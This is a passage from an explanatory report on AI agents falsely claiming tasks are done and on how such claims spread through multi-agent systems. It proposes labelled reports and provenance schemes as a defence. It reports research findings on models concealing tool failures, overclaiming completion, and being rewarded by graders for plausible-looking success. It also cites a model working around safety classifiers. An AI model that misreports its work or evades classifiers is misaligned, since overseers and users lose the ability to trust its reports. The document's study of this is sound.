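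Across all types of failure, the model was dishonest in 14.1 percent of cases. It was never dishonest under the standard prompt when it received an error signal, but it was dishonest in 45.3 percent of cases when the status was "ok" and the value was blacked out. Agent A's copy command also gave no error signal. Only one of the 5,111 responses gave a value with a warning that it might be unreliable.

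An error signal doesn't always lead an agent to report a failure. Guo and colleagues' broken tools also returned error messages, and most of their agents still concealed the failure. Sethi and colleagues mainly tested one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with one simple question at a time. Guo and colleagues used mostly different models and longer tasks, which gave the agent other ways to produce an answer and often required a fixed format. A clear signal probably helps most when the agent has nothing to do except report it.

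The wording of a tool's output also affects how often agents overclaim. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) compared misleading and clear wordings of the same tool results. With misleading wording, agents overclaimed in 62 to 100 percent of answers, depending on the kind of claim. Clear wording cut the rate to 8 percent for claims about scope, 0 percent for claims of completeness and 20 percent for claims that should have expressed uncertainty. For instance, agents were less likely to assume that an archive contained only the 20 items a search returned if the tool made clear that the search didn't show this. Clear wording hardly reduced overclaiming about where an identifier came from, which still occurred in 94 percent of answers.

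Fixed answer formats also encourage false reports. Many of Guo and colleagues' tasks required the agent to choose from a list of options or reply only with structured data. When the researchers dropped this requirement for three models, the share of unreported failures fell from 87.5 to 47.5 percent for DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, from 95 to 72.5 percent for Kimi-k2 and from 87.5 to 52.5 percent for GLM-4.5. Fixed formats make agents' output easier for programs to read, but if the format has no place to report a problem, an agent that can't open a file must either break the format or guess.

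Sethi and colleagues reduced dishonest answers from 14.1 to 0.87 percent by instructing the model to begin its answer with a line declaring the retrieval "OK" or "FAILED". Two other instructions, which told the model to check the tool's output but named no failure state, left the rate at 4.5 and 6.5 percent. The researchers also examined the prompts of nine agent frameworks and found that none told the model what to do when a tool fails. When they added their instruction to CrewAI's prompt, the rate fell from 28.3 to 6.1 percent.

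They conclude that the missing failure state is the main cause. The comparison doesn't fully isolate that cause, because the successful instruction also listed the kinds of output that count as failure, such as an empty result or unreadable text. Every tool result was also unusable, so the study didn't test how often a model with this instruction would declare a failure when the data was good.

Sethi and colleagues tested only "OK" and "FAILED". Many status fields, including the one in A2A, also have no value for "partly done". This gap probably distorts reports in a similar way, though no experiment here tests that. An agent that has copied 9,400 of 10,000 records has to report either success or failure, and "completed" is closer to the truth. The AppWorld results suggest that adding values to a field wouldn't be enough on its own. The field there accepted "fail", and two architectures used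 it, but react and plan_exec never did.

When Guo and colleagues told agents not to guess and to report anything unusual, unreported failures fell by 33 to 48 percentage points in the three models they tested, but still occurred in 25 to 50 percent of runs. Removing the second task from the download jobs reduced unreported failures by only 2.5 to 20 points.

### Rewards, budgets and other conjectures

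These experiments show which conditions make false reports more common, but not why models tend to claim success when work is incomplete. The leading explanation is that training rewards such claims. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and a program, a person or another model scores each attempt. If the grader sees mainly the final report, a convincing account of unfinished work may score as well as finished work, and better than an honest admission that the work is unfinished.

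The most direct evidence is OpenAI's account of its own model o3, as reported by Smyth and colleagues. OpenAI attributed o3's false claims about its actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. Only OpenAI could inspect the training, so its account deserves weight, but it is one company's explanation of one model. Smyth and colleagues also cite Wen and colleagues (2025), who found that training on human ratings can make models more convincing without making them correspondingly more accurate. Smyth and colleagues say their own study doesn't test whether this kind of training pressure causes overclaiming.

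They consider two versions of the explanation. In one, the grader can't distinguish finished work from a good description of it, so the model learns to produce the description. In the other, the training tasks are so easy that the model always finishes the work it reports. It could then learn to claim completion instead of learning to complete tasks, and nobody would notice until it was given a long or tedious task. Fixing the first problem would require graders that examine the trace, while fixing the second would require training tasks hard enough that the model sometimes reports work it hasn't finished.

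A second conjecture is that limits on time or steps cause agents to stop early. Smyth and colleagues cite controlled studies in which agents trained on short interactions stopped too soon even when they could have continued, and in which agents did not use all their allowed tool calls. Those studies support the idea that budgets cause unfinished work, but an agent that stops early can still report that the work is unfinished. Hard limits also don't explain much of the evidence above. Every run in OverclaimBench ended because the agent stopped on its own, and in *CURA* only six of the 71 failures reached the maximum number of steps.

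Some false reports may come from poor checking and have little to do with rewards. In follow-up tests, Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single proof with a faulty step. In some runs, the model approved the proof and restated the faulty step correctly without noting the change, while claiming to have checked the argument line by line. They suggest the model may have reconstructed a familiar proof instead of checking the one in the file. If so, the report misstated how the model reached its verdict, but the model may have had no internal sign of the error.

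Logs of ordinary work often show that a report was wrong but not why. For this reason, Tang and colleagues could not determine the cause in 48 percent of the cases of misreporting they found.

### What training has changed

After diagnosing the problem in o3, OpenAI trained its models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. Guo and colleagues think this probably explains some of GPT-5's results. When the document it had to download didn't exist, GPT-5 reported the problem every time, while every other model concealed it in at least 42 percent of runs. But GPT-5 did much worse on similar tasks, leaving the failure unreported in 62.5 percent of runs with a broken file reader and 72.5 percent of runs without a download tool. If the training caused the good result, its effect was narrow. Nobody outside OpenAI can compare GPT-5 with a version that didn't have the training,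 so this explanation remains a plausible guess.

The GPT-5.6 models came out after that intervention, but in OverclaimBench they still claimed a complete review in 48.4 percent of their incomplete runs. If omissions are counted too, they misled in 93.6 percent of those runs. Smyth and colleagues didn't test o3, so we can't tell from these figures whether OpenAI's models have improved, but we can tell that training has not removed the problem.

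Developers now check for this behaviour themselves and report the results in system cards, which describe how a company tested a new model. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in the cards for its Claude 5 models, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours found in coding work. Companies choose their own tests and definitions, so scores from different companies aren't directly comparable.

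Newer models are not always more honest. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. It more often complies when a developer's standing instructions, called the system prompt, direct it to assert something it knows to be false. In OverclaimBench, by contrast, nobody asked the models for a false statement. This compliance matters to multi-agent systems because a developer or an orchestrator writes each subagent's instructions, and badly written ones could press a subagent to report success.

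An overall score can hide such a decline. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the card, notes that Mythos 5.1 did better overall than its predecessor Mythos 5 on Anthropic's automated alignment tests, and slightly worse than Opus 5. It also describes signs of misbehaviour aimed at finishing tasks, such as working around safety classifiers. Anthropic's monitoring found no long-term strategic deception by the model, but a model can report a false "done" without such deception, so the finding offers little reassurance to an agent deciding whether to believe a completion claim.

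## How an unverified claim spreads to other agents

A wrong "done" does more damage when other agents repeat it and act on it. In the invented migration example, A's claim passed through the orchestrator to B and then to the user. The claim became broader and more certain along the way, even though nobody compared the records.

### A relay turns an inference into a fact

Suppose A had written more carefully, "The copy command ended without an error, so the records should be in the new table." This is an inference, and its evidence is in the same sentence. The orchestrator then writes to B, "The records are in the new table." B deletes the old table and logs, "Old table removed after confirmed migration." An agent that reads the log next week will conclude that someone confirmed the migration. Each agent changed only a few words, and the only evidence is still that the copy command ended without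 an error.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) states that "an error gains authority each time an agent relays it". The paper recommends that testers plant known errors at the points where one agent delegates to another and watch how far they spread, a method called fault injection.

Some evidence suggests that a current model relays claims in this way. Smyth and colleagues quote a statement from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 that the model can pass subagents' claims to users without verifying them. The statement comes from a review of a near-final draft of the card, written at Anthropic's request by another of its models, Mythos 5. Mythos 5 compared the draft with internal records and objected that it did not discuss how Opus 5 behaves when it directs other agents. According to the review, "internal reports and preliminary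 measurements suggested" the relaying. The review gives no rate, although the statement sounds like a measured result when quoted alone. Anthropic called the review "broadly reasonable" and said that it plans to include settings with several agents in future assessments.

The finding has therefore itself been relayed several times, and a reader who sees only the quoted clause misses the words "preliminary" and "suggested". Mythos 5 could also use subagents for the review, and the published text doesn't show which findings came from them.

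Other models may behave differently. *Section 4a*, a set of third-party notes on the system card for the earlier model Mythos Preview, mentions that pilot users reported the model was resilient to wrong conclusions from subagents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than previous models to falsely claim that it has completed a task. But an agent can be careful about its own work and still pass on a subagent's claim without checking it. This may partly explain why main agents in Smyth and colleagues' delegation experiment disclosed gaps less often when they used subagents.

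### A summary drops the qualification

Suppose A's four-sentence report ends with "I have not compared the row counts," and the orchestrator has to condense the report to one line for B. The last sentence is easy to cut because it describes something A didn't do. B then receives an accurate summary of what A did, but doesn't learn that the row counts are unchecked, which should have stopped it from proceeding.

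The qualification can also disappear before the first report. Anthropic used automated tools to review about 1.5 million episodes from Opus 5's training. The clearest worrying pattern was confident answers that the model's own reasoning did not support. In one episode, Opus 5 had to work out how a flat pattern would fold into a cube. In its private reasoning, it chose B because it took B to be the typical answer to such puzzles. It then told the user that only one option kept the diagonals consistent, though it had not done that analysis. If a subagent had sent this answer to an orchestrator, the orchestrator could not have seen that it was a guess, because the subagent's reasoning stays in its own context. In monitored internal use, Anthropic saw comparably serious cases in fewer than 0.01 percent of completions, so the training episodes don't show how often this happens in practice.

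In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) injected faults, including lost qualifications, into three multi-agent systems. They had a model rewrite agents' messages by replacing facts with plausible errors, turning words such as "likely" into definite statements, or adding invented steps of reasoning. With these altered messages, MetaGPT, in which agents with different roles work in sequence to write a program, still solved 45 percent of the tasks it could normally solve when it used GPT-5 and 23 percent when it used DeepSeek-V3. GPT-5 did better because it more often checked the messages against the original task. The study doesn't report the effect of removing qualifications separately from that of the invented facts, which probably did more damage.

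Communication faults can also remove qualifications from a report. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran multi-agent systems more than 29,000 times and successfully disrupted messages between agents in 15,882 of those runs, for instance by losing, delaying, corrupting or cutting short a message. Among the failed runs with complete records, 20.7 percent gave no immediate sign that anything was wrong. The figure was 76.2 percent when the fault had removed only part of a message's content. A receiver can notice that a message hasn't arrived, but a message that lacks one piece of evidence may still read as complete. The study tested communication faults rather than careless summaries, but a receiver is in much the same position whichever of the two removed the caveat.

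### Repetitions of one source look like confirmation

Before B deletes the old table, it might look for confirmation. It would find the copy marked as completed in the shared task list, and it would read in both the orchestrator's message and a progress note in the project folder that the records have moved. The three sources agree, but A set the task's status and the other two are based on A's report, so all three trace back to one command that ended without an error.

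*When Truth Is Distributed* (Yan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that followed a false claim through a group of five agents. The agents had to locate an object after several moves, for example a turnip that people had carried between a pantry, a box and a bottle. Each agent knew about only some of the moves, but together they knew enough to find the answer. They exchanged testimony and then discussed it for three rounds.

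The researchers ran 120 such stories with each of three models, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Grok-4.5. In one version all five agents were honest, and in the other, one of the two agents that had seen the last move gave a false account. The researchers counted only the other four agents' votes. At least three of the four chose the right location in 72.5 percent of runs when everyone was honest, but in only 14.2 percent when one agent gave a false account.

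The true account was available in both versions, because the second witness always reported it. The three agents that hadn't seen the last move cited both witnesses about equally often, but they endorsed the false location in about 71 percent of their statements and the true one in about 25 percent. By the last round, among agents that held only one of the two accounts, the chain of messages back to the original testimony averaged 2.66 steps for the false account and 1.33 for the true one. An agent at the end of such a chain may have heard the claim from several other agents, none of whom saw the turnip move.

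A false claim can also mislead agents after its source has left. In another test with GPT-5.5, the key witness left before the discussion began. When it left no testimony, the remaining four agents reached the right answer in 93 of 120 stories, so they had enough information without it. When it left false testimony, they got only about 37 right, a drop of 46.7 percentage points. In the last round, 273 honest agents across all runs still cited the departed witness's account, and 197 of them adopted its conclusion. An orchestrator therefore can't undo a subagent's false report just by shutting down the subagent.

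The false accounts in this experiment were lies designed by the researchers, so the rates may not apply to honest mistakes. The version in which the witness leaves is closer to an ordinary false "done", because nobody stays to defend the claim. In a third of the stories, the liar invented one more move after the real last one. This lie didn't contradict the honest witness but made its testimony look out of date, and a careful person might have believed it too. It did the most harm of the three kinds of lie the researchers tested. A false "migration done" can likewise make an earlier note that 600 records are still to be copied look out of date.

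### How the errors add up

In a hypothetical example, agents finish 80 percent of their subtasks and report all of those as "done", but they also report half of the unfinished ones as "done". Out of 100 subtasks, the orchestrator receives 90 reports of "done", of which 80 are true. Each report therefore has about an 89 percent chance of being true, close to the estimates for the airline and retail agents in Advani's data.

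If a job has five subtasks and the errors are independent, the chance that all five reports of "done" are true is (80/90)<sup>5</sup>, or 55 percent. If five orchestrators each collect five such reports and then tell a higher orchestrator that their part is done, the higher orchestrator receives five reports of "done", but the chance that all 25 subtasks are finished is 5 percent.

However, errors are often not independent. If all five agents use the same copy script, they will tend to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, their reports are always all true or all false, and the chance that all five are true rises to 89 percent, the same as for one report. But all five reports would then be false in one job in nine, compared with about one in 59,000 if the errors were independent.

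Shared errors are more misleading when several agents report on the same subtask, because the orchestrator may take their agreement as proof. With the figures above, if five agents check independently and all report "done", the chance that the subtask is finished rises to 99 percent. If four of the five only repeat the first agent's report, the chance stays at 89 percent.

In an intermediate case, a fifth of the unfinished subtasks might have a fault that misleads every checker, such as a row limit that raises no error, while the checkers err independently on the rest. If each checker is wrong about half of the unfinished subtasks overall, a subtask that five checkers report as "done" is 95 percent likely to be finished. Adding more checkers of the same kind barely helps, since the probability can never exceed 95.2 percent.

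| What the orchestrator has when five agents report "done" | Chance that everything reported is finished |
|---|---|
| Five different subtasks, independent errors | 55% |
| Five different subtasks, fully shared errors | 89% |
| Five independent checks of one subtask | 99% |
| Five checks of one subtask, where some faults mislead every checker | 95% |
| One report on one subtask, repeated four times | 89% |

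Agents that run on the same model probably share many errors. In one Anthropic experiment, 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, and 18 gave their code branch the same name. When Anthropic asked another group of agents to build something impressive, over half chose one of the same two kinds of program, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures although they could have warned one another. Anthropic expects more variety in ordinary use, where agents have different contexts and run on different models. The experiments didn't measure how often agents make the same false completion claim, so a developer can't use them to tell which row of the table applies.

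### An irreversible step destroys the evidence

When B deleted the old table, it also destroyed the evidence against A's report. Smaller steps can do the same, such as overwriting a file or clearing a temporary folder after a job that seems to have succeeded. Other agents then have to rely on the report, which looks more reliable than it is because no contrary evidence remains.

In an August 2026 blog post, *The AI agent that deleted 474 of my files was right*, Rajiv describes an agent that tidied a folder of personal notes. It reported that it had deleted 474 files and that most of their content was now stored elsewhere. The folder was under version control, which keeps earlier versions of every file, so the deleted notes were still available. Rajiv counted the deletions in the record of changes, opened four of the files that the agent had kept, and compared eight rows of a new spreadsheet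 with the notes they came from. Everything he checked matched the report. If the agent had also erased the history, the report would have been just as convincing, but nobody could have compared the spreadsheet with the notes.

Zhou and colleagues found that when a run recovered from a communication fault, it was most often because the evidence could travel by a second route. Agents in a flat arrangement completed 53 percent of their tasks despite the faults, compared with about 3 percent for agents working in sequence or in a hierarchy. Nearly all of this advantage arose at the handoff where one agent passes its evidence to another that verifies it or makes a decision, and mainly when the evidence had another path to the second agent.

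A better model helped much less than that second path. Switching to the flat arrangement rescued between 19 and 27 percent of the runs that had failed, while switching to a different model rescued at most 4.5 percent. The researchers also tested a mechanism for recovering lost evidence, which worked as long as one path remained unaffected but failed when the same fault had reached all of them. When B deletes the old table, it likewise closes the only other path.

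### Each agent leaves the shared task to the others

An orchestrator can also reach a false conclusion when every report it receives is true. On the night he checked the deletions, Rajiv had also sent out eight agents in parallel, each to convert a different code repository to the same file format. All eight finished and accurately reported success. But none had updated the project's shared tracking document, because each assumed the others might be editing it and left it alone to avoid a conflict.

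This was a sensible precaution for any one agent, since two agents editing the same file at once can overwrite each other's work. But all eight agents took it, which left the tracker out of date. No single report contained an error that a reader could have caught. Someone reading all eight together could have noticed that none mentioned the tracker, but only by thinking of a task that nobody had reported on.

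This is one person's account of one night's work. Anthropic saw a similar tendency in an experiment in which groups of agents spent 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. Agents on two older models often changed the same files, and many of their changes conflicted and never made it into the game. Agents on the newer models Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, but largely by keeping to their own files. Only agents on Sonnet 5 shared files and still had a high rate of accepted changes. The experiment measured conflicts, not forgotten tasks, but agents that avoid one another's files are likely to neglect a file they all share.

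A neglected tracker can mislead the next agent, because it is a status report too. Rajiv resumed a project after a month's break, and its notes listed fourteen repositories that still needed converting. A two-minute check showed that unrelated work had since emptied some of them and that there were new ones missing from the notes. The notes had been correct when written, but an agent that relied on them now would have looked for work in the emptied repositories and missed the new ones.

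### How receivers treat an unreliable source

The spread of unverified claims would matter less if agents noticed which sources to doubt. To test whether they do, Anthropic gave a listener agent ten to fifteen decisions to make, such as which of two routes to take, in a world it couldn't see. Its only information came from four scripted scouts, whose reports partly overlapped. One scout lied at a fixed rate. The listener received no warning that any scout might be unreliable, but it could work this out because the liar's reports would eventually contradict the honest ones.

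Newer models generally did better. As the liar lied more often, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62 percent, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85 percent. Some current models can therefore learn to discount a bad source without prompting.

An orchestrator usually has a harder time spotting a false report than the listener did. The scouts described overlapping parts of the same world, but an orchestrator normally gives each subagent a separate subtask to avoid duplicated work. A false "done" about the customer records doesn't contradict a report about the website. The listener also heard from the same scouts repeatedly, while a subagent often delivers a single report before its work ends.

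An agent's instructions can also prevent it from acting on what it notices. Jia and colleagues tested a fault they call blind trust, in which an agent is instructed to accept everything from a particular agent. One system they tested, Table-Critic, answers questions about tables. One agent produces an answer, and a judge checks it and sends it back for correction if it finds a mistake. The researchers told the judge to trust the other agent unconditionally, then planted errors in that agent's reasoning.

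The system solved only 6.3 percent of the questions it could normally solve when it used GPT-5, compared with 70.6 percent when it used DeepSeek-V3, a weaker model. The researchers attribute this to GPT-5 following the bad instruction more strictly, whereas DeepSeek-V3 often ignored it and challenged the suspicious answers. Although DeepSeek-V3 normally solves fewer of the questions, with the bad instruction it got about 55 percent of all questions right, compared with about 5 percent for GPT-5. In MetaGPT, where each agent builds on the previous one's output, blind trust meant the system solved none of the tasks it could normally solve.

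Few developers would write such an instruction explicitly, but one who wants to save time and tokens might tell an agent that the test agent has already verified the code and not to repeat the checks. A model that follows instructions closely would then have a reason to ignore a mistake it could see. The result also shows that a more capable model isn't enough to fix the problem, although the evidence comes from one system and two models that newer ones have since replaced.

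### Why general distrust also does harm

Making agents more suspicious of one another could also lead them to reject true information, as a second experiment by Anthropic illustrates. It used hidden-profile tasks, which psychologists developed to study human groups. Four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates or two properties. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option. Each agent also held private facts, which showed that the other option was better. To choose correctly, an agent had to realize that its private information mattered, and the others had to believe it despite the apparent consensus.

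Anthropic ran 400 such discussions for each model. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85 percent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 percent for groups of the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time, so the tasks were easy. The groups failed because of how they shared and weighed what they knew.

In human groups, people either never mention the facts that only they know or don't press them once a consensus has formed. Anthropic considers its results consistent with this pattern, but the scores don't show which of the two failures occurred. Only the second involves too little trust in a lone source. In Yan and colleagues' experiment, agents regularly cited the honest witness but still voted for the wrong location. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a similar result from Silo-Bench, a study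 of 1,620 experiments in which agents exchanged the right information but often failed to combine it into a correct answer. Making agents share more is therefore only part of the solution.

The migration could turn into a hidden-profile task if a fourth agent, D, answered customers' emails and heard from one customer who couldn't log in. The task list already shows the copy as completed, C has reported that the service is healthy, and the orchestrator has told everyone that the migration succeeded. D's report would be the only sign of the 600 missing records, and no other agent could confirm it. If agents followed a rule to discount unconfirmed claims, they would dismiss D's report and accept A's, because several agents have repeated A's.

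Making agents less trusting would help in the first of Anthropic's two experiments, where the listener had to doubt one source among four, and hurt in the second, where the groups had to believe one member against three. Anthropic points out that people don't apply a single level of trust to every situation. A court, for example, discounts testimony from a witness with an interest in the outcome but protects a lone witness from being ignored. Every model Anthropic tested could explain that sources have motives and that agreement isn't proof, but the models often didn't act on this unprompted.

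Yan and colleagues tested a milder form of distrust by adding three observers with no evidence of their own to the groups that contained a liar. When the observers only read the finished discussion and voted, they settled on the false location in 18 runs, compared with 51 for the participants. They found the true location about as often as the participants did, in 32 runs compared with 31. When the observers also took part in the discussion, wrong majorities fell by 90 percent, but correct majorities also became less common.

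The observers mostly replaced wrong answers with no answer. Like failing closed, this is a good tradeoff before an irreversible step such as B's. Before a step that anyone can easily undo, it would delay finished work without helping the agents find out whether the records had arrived.

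## Stating the basis in the message

A receiver that could see how a reporter came to each claim could decide which reports to trust, rather than trusting or distrusting all of them. Developers and researchers have proposed many ways to include this basis in the message, most of them in 2026.

### The fields of a labelled report

Agent A's message, "migration done", gave only a status, while a labelled report has seven fields. The last column below shows what A could truthfully have written about the claim B's step depended on.

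| Field | What it records | A's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Exact claim | A statement that is either true or false | "All 10,000 records are in the new table" |
| Basis | Observed, inferred, assumed or relayed | Inferred, on the premise that the copy command reports an error if it leaves records behind |
| Evidence | A pointer to a record in the trace | Output of the copy command, tool call 12 |
| Time | When the reporter looked | 14:05 |
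| Scope | The records, version or conditions that the evidence covers | How the command ended, but no individual records |
| Not done | Work or checks the reader might expect | "I have not counted the rows in either table" |
| Checked by | Anyone else who has looked | Nobody |

A would list "the copy command ended without an error" as a separate claim and label it "observed". Agent Evidence, a 2026 draft standard for records of agents' work, likewise says that a whole answer is usually too broad to treat as one claim.

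The "not done" field matters most in this example. *Report Proof in Handoffs*, one developer's rule for coding agents, tells them to replace phrases such as "looks good" with the exact checks they ran and to name any they skipped. The "checked by" field can hold a verification, which is the result of a check, or a review, which is somebody's verdict. Agent Evidence keeps the two separate. Neither entry should overwrite the other, since a document can pass a format check while a human editor still asks for changes.

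AI Engineer (2026) adds the next step and its owner to what a "done" report should include. These fields might have helped the eight agents that each left updating the shared tracking document to the others, because every report would have had to name someone to update it.

### What B would do differently

B can use these fields only if the orchestrator passes them on. If it does, B reads that A inferred the claim and that nobody has counted the rows. B counts them, finds 10,000 in the old table and 9,400 in the new one, and leaves the old table alone. A can then copy the missing 600 rows.

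In the original story, B hadn't been told to check, and a bare "done" didn't prompt it to. The labelled report names the missing check, so B doesn't have to work out what might have gone wrong.

C would also replace "healthy" with a report that the service answered one request at 14:12 and that C had not tried to log in as any customer. The orchestrator could no longer combine the three reports into "the migration succeeded" without leaving out something it had read.

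### Rules for passing labels on

Labels help several agents only if they survive being repeated and combined. Three rules make that possible.

**A relayed claim stays relayed, however many agents repeat it, until an agent observes the state again.** When the orchestrator tells B that the records are in the new table, it should add "relayed from A, who inferred it". If B then counts the rows, it makes a new observed claim with its own timestamp and leaves A's entry unchanged.

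*Stored Is Not Supported* applies this rule to agents' memory. Under its scheme, a message from an authenticated sender can show that the sender reported something, but it never becomes an observation of what was reported. A claim that depends on a hypothesis or on unverified retrieved text cannot become an observation either.

The scheme also has a test for whether two claims really confirm each other. The software traces each claim back to its original sources, which form the sets R<sub>u</sub> and R<sub>v</sub>. The claims count as independent only if neither set is empty and the two have no source in common:

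R<sub>u</sub> ≠ ∅, R<sub>v</sub> ≠ ∅ and R<sub>u</sub> ∩ R<sub>v</sub> = ∅

The migration's task list, orchestrator message and progress note all lead back to A's copy command, so B would have one source instead of three. But the test doesn't catch every shared error. Two agents that count rows with the same faulty script have separate sources but make the same mistake.

The researchers tested their rules on 24 cases they had written themselves. In 19 of them, an agent was about to make an unsupported claim. The full rules blocked all 19 and allowed the five supported claims, while a simpler rule based on source tags allowed 18 of the 19 unsupported ones. This suggests that naming the source isn't enough. However, the test didn't involve a language model, so it shows only that the rules work as designed.

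**A conclusion can't be more likely than its least likely necessary premise, and it is often less likely.** Suppose the old table is safe to delete only if all the records have arrived, no other program still reads the table, and the company has no legal duty to keep it. If these premises are 99, 95 and 90 percent likely, the conclusion can't be more than 90 percent likely. If they are also independent, it is about 85 percent likely.

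The rule covers only premises that the conclusion needs, so a second, less careful row count doesn't weaken a good one. The four kinds of basis have no fixed order of reliability, so a label alone doesn't show which premise is weakest. The orchestrator should therefore list the premises with their labels instead of giving the conclusion a single grade.

One person's instructions for coding agents, republished on SkillsMP, allow binding statements, such as requirements and review findings, to be based only on what the user stated, what the agent observed, project rules, or valid deductions. An agent may use a "working assumption" to continue an investigation, but the assumption is not binding.

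**"Unknown" and "partly done" are permitted answers.** Agent Evidence requires a program to mark missing facts as, for example, "unknown", "unavailable", "expired" or "not collected", and forbids it to infer success from them. Kubernetes, by contrast, treats a missing probe as a passed one. Agent Evidence also lets a claim be "partially supported" or "unverified", so A could use "partially supported" for 9,400 records out of 10,000.

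In an experiment by Sethi and colleagues, requiring an "OK" or "FAILED" line sharply reduced dishonest answers, which suggests that such options can change what agents report. But the receiver also needs a rule for what to do with "unknown". For B, "unknown" should mean that the old table stays.

### What existing formats record

PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard, records how data and other objects came about. It describes entities, activities and agents, and links them with relations such as "used", "was generated by" and "was derived from". The new table is an entity, the copy command is an activity that used the old table and generated the new one, and A is the agent associated with it. This description would be the same whether the command copied 9,400 records or 10,000, because PROV records the table's origin without assessing claims about it.

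*Soei* (2026), a system for teams of programming agents, uses PROV's pattern for a graph that also contains claims and proofs. The software attaches a confidence value to each link it infers, along with the identifiers of the logged events it used, so a reader can tell inferred links from recorded ones.

Agent Evidence uses the same pattern for origins and adds a status for each claim: supported, partially supported, unsupported, contradicted, unverified or not applicable. The program that assembles the record assigns the status. A claim counts as supported if at least one source supports it and no equally authoritative source contradicts it. The status describes how much support a claim has, but not how the reporter came to it. A poorly written program could link "all 10,000 records are in the new table" to the output of the copy command and mark the claim as supported, although an exit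 code is weak evidence for it.

Docs.rs' *Enum TruthStatus* documents a list of eight labels from bcx-model, a software library at version 0.1.0:

- Observed: a local component saw the fact for itself.
- Declared: one of the participants made the claim.
- Verified: a signature, capability or proof validated for the claim.
- Enforced: the decision followed from a policy that the record names.
- Attested: a verifier assessed evidence from the running software or the hardware.
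- Acknowledged: a second participant put its signature to its own account of what happened.
- Witnessed: a service independent of the participants logged a commitment.
- Unknown: there is no evidence good enough to rely on.

The list separates observed claims from declared ones, but it has no label for inferences or assumptions, so A's inference would have to go under "declared". "Verified" also has a narrower meaning than most readers expect. If A signed its false claim, a program could validate the signature and label the claim "verified" without anyone counting the rows.

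The software in *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) runs beside the working agent and copies its messages, tool calls and results, without asking the agent for labels. A separate model then groups these records into steps and adds links such as "produces", "checked by" and "supports". A person can start from a claim in the final report and follow the links back to the original tool output.

In one of the two case studies, an agent added a function to NetworkX, a library for analysing networks. After the function passed its tests, the agent noticed that missing nodes needed special handling, and added a fix and another test. In its closing status, the agent mentioned one passing test run. The graph showed which test covered which behaviour, and so how much of the work the evidence for "done" covered.

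The copied records are reliable, but the links are the second model's interpretation, which Kim and colleagues acknowledge can be incomplete, unstable or wrong. They didn't measure whether reviewers find more errors with the graph. *From Agent Traces to Trust* explains that such links are hard to get right because agents paraphrase, summarize and combine evidence before they use it. According to the survey, reliably tracing individual claims through long runs is an unsolved problem.

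### Labels in developers' own rules

The wording closest to "observed, inferred, assumed" comes from individual developers' instructions to their agents. *Label Speculation as Inferred or Unknown* tells a coding agent to mark claims in a code review as observed, inferred, assumed or unknown. Its example is "this cannot happen", which may mean only that the agent found no code that would cause it. *Claim Verification Rule*, a file in a software package, requires the agent to label anything it concluded from a text search as inferred until it has read the file it searched. A search for "error" can come back empty because the code uses the word "failure". The package includes a small program that reminds the agent of the rule.

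*Status block contract* covers a narrower problem. In its author's system, a subagent could run out of turns or crash after creating its output file, and the orchestrator would treat the file as a success. Each subagent now has to declare whether its run ended properly, separately from any verdict on the work. MoltChat Agent Commons' *How to coordinate multiple agents on one task* proposes a shared table with columns for each result's source, the age of the data, the fetch time, the reporter and the verifier. A second agent has to fetch the source for itself before anyone marks the result as done.

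Formal standards are at an early stage. Bu (2026), in *Security Principal and Verifier Binding for Agent Communication Protocols*, warns that a protocol can imply too much if it merges claims about authority, identity and evidence into one token, because different parties have to verify each claim. Mashayekhi (2026), in *Auditable Model Deliberation*, proposes classifying evidence by its origin in public records of models' deliberations. Both are individual Internet-Drafts, which anyone may submit and which expire after six months.

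| Scheme | What it records | Who fills it in | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROV | How an object came about | Software or people | Established standard, not designed for agents' claims |
| Agent Evidence | Support, sources, checks, reviews and gaps | The program that assembles the record | Draft, version 0.1 |
| TruthStatus | One of eight labels | The program that uses the library | Version 0.1.0 |
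| LEDGER | Links from claims to actions, files and checks | A separate model, from copied records | Research prototype |
| *Soei* | Links with a confidence value and supporting events | Software, from logged events | Research prototype |
| *Label Speculation as Inferred or Unknown* | Observed, inferred, assumed or unknown | The working agent | One developer's rule |
| *Claim Verification Rule* | Verified, inferred or uncertain | The working agent, with reminders | Rule file in one package |
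| SkillsMP file | The kind of source or assumption behind a claim | The working agent | One person's instructions |
| *Status block contract* | Whether the run ended properly | The subagent | One project's rule |
| MoltChat Agent Commons | Source, age, fetch time, reporter and verifier | The reporting agent and a second agent | Anonymous community page |

A developer could put any of these labels into the free-form metadata of an A2A task. An agent from another organisation would understand them only if it used the same scheme, and none of the schemes discussed here that were made for agents is widely established.

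### An agent that overclaims can also write "observed"

In most of the developers' schemes above, the working agent chooses the label, so an agent that misreports its work can also misreport the basis. Claude Sonnet 5 reported that it had read 240 proofs when it had opened only one, and it could just as easily have labelled that claim "observed".

One answer is to let the framework fill in the fields it can determine. The framework runs the tools, so it can record which call ran, when, and what came back. It can also distinguish a database query from a message by another agent. It could therefore reject the label "observed" for a row count if no tool call had counted any rows. But it can't easily determine whether an exit code is good evidence that all the records arrived. The agent still has to supply the claim, its scope and the reasoning.

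*PCM* goes furthest in this direction. A service outside the agent's control, called the signer, keeps a log that the agent can't write to. The signer grades each tool result by who delivered it. A result gets the higher grade only if it comes from a separate program that ran the tool. A result from the agent's own process gets the lower grade, even if the agent writes the higher one into its data. The receiver's software then marks each claim as proven, unproven or failed, and never marks a claim as proven based only on what the agent says.

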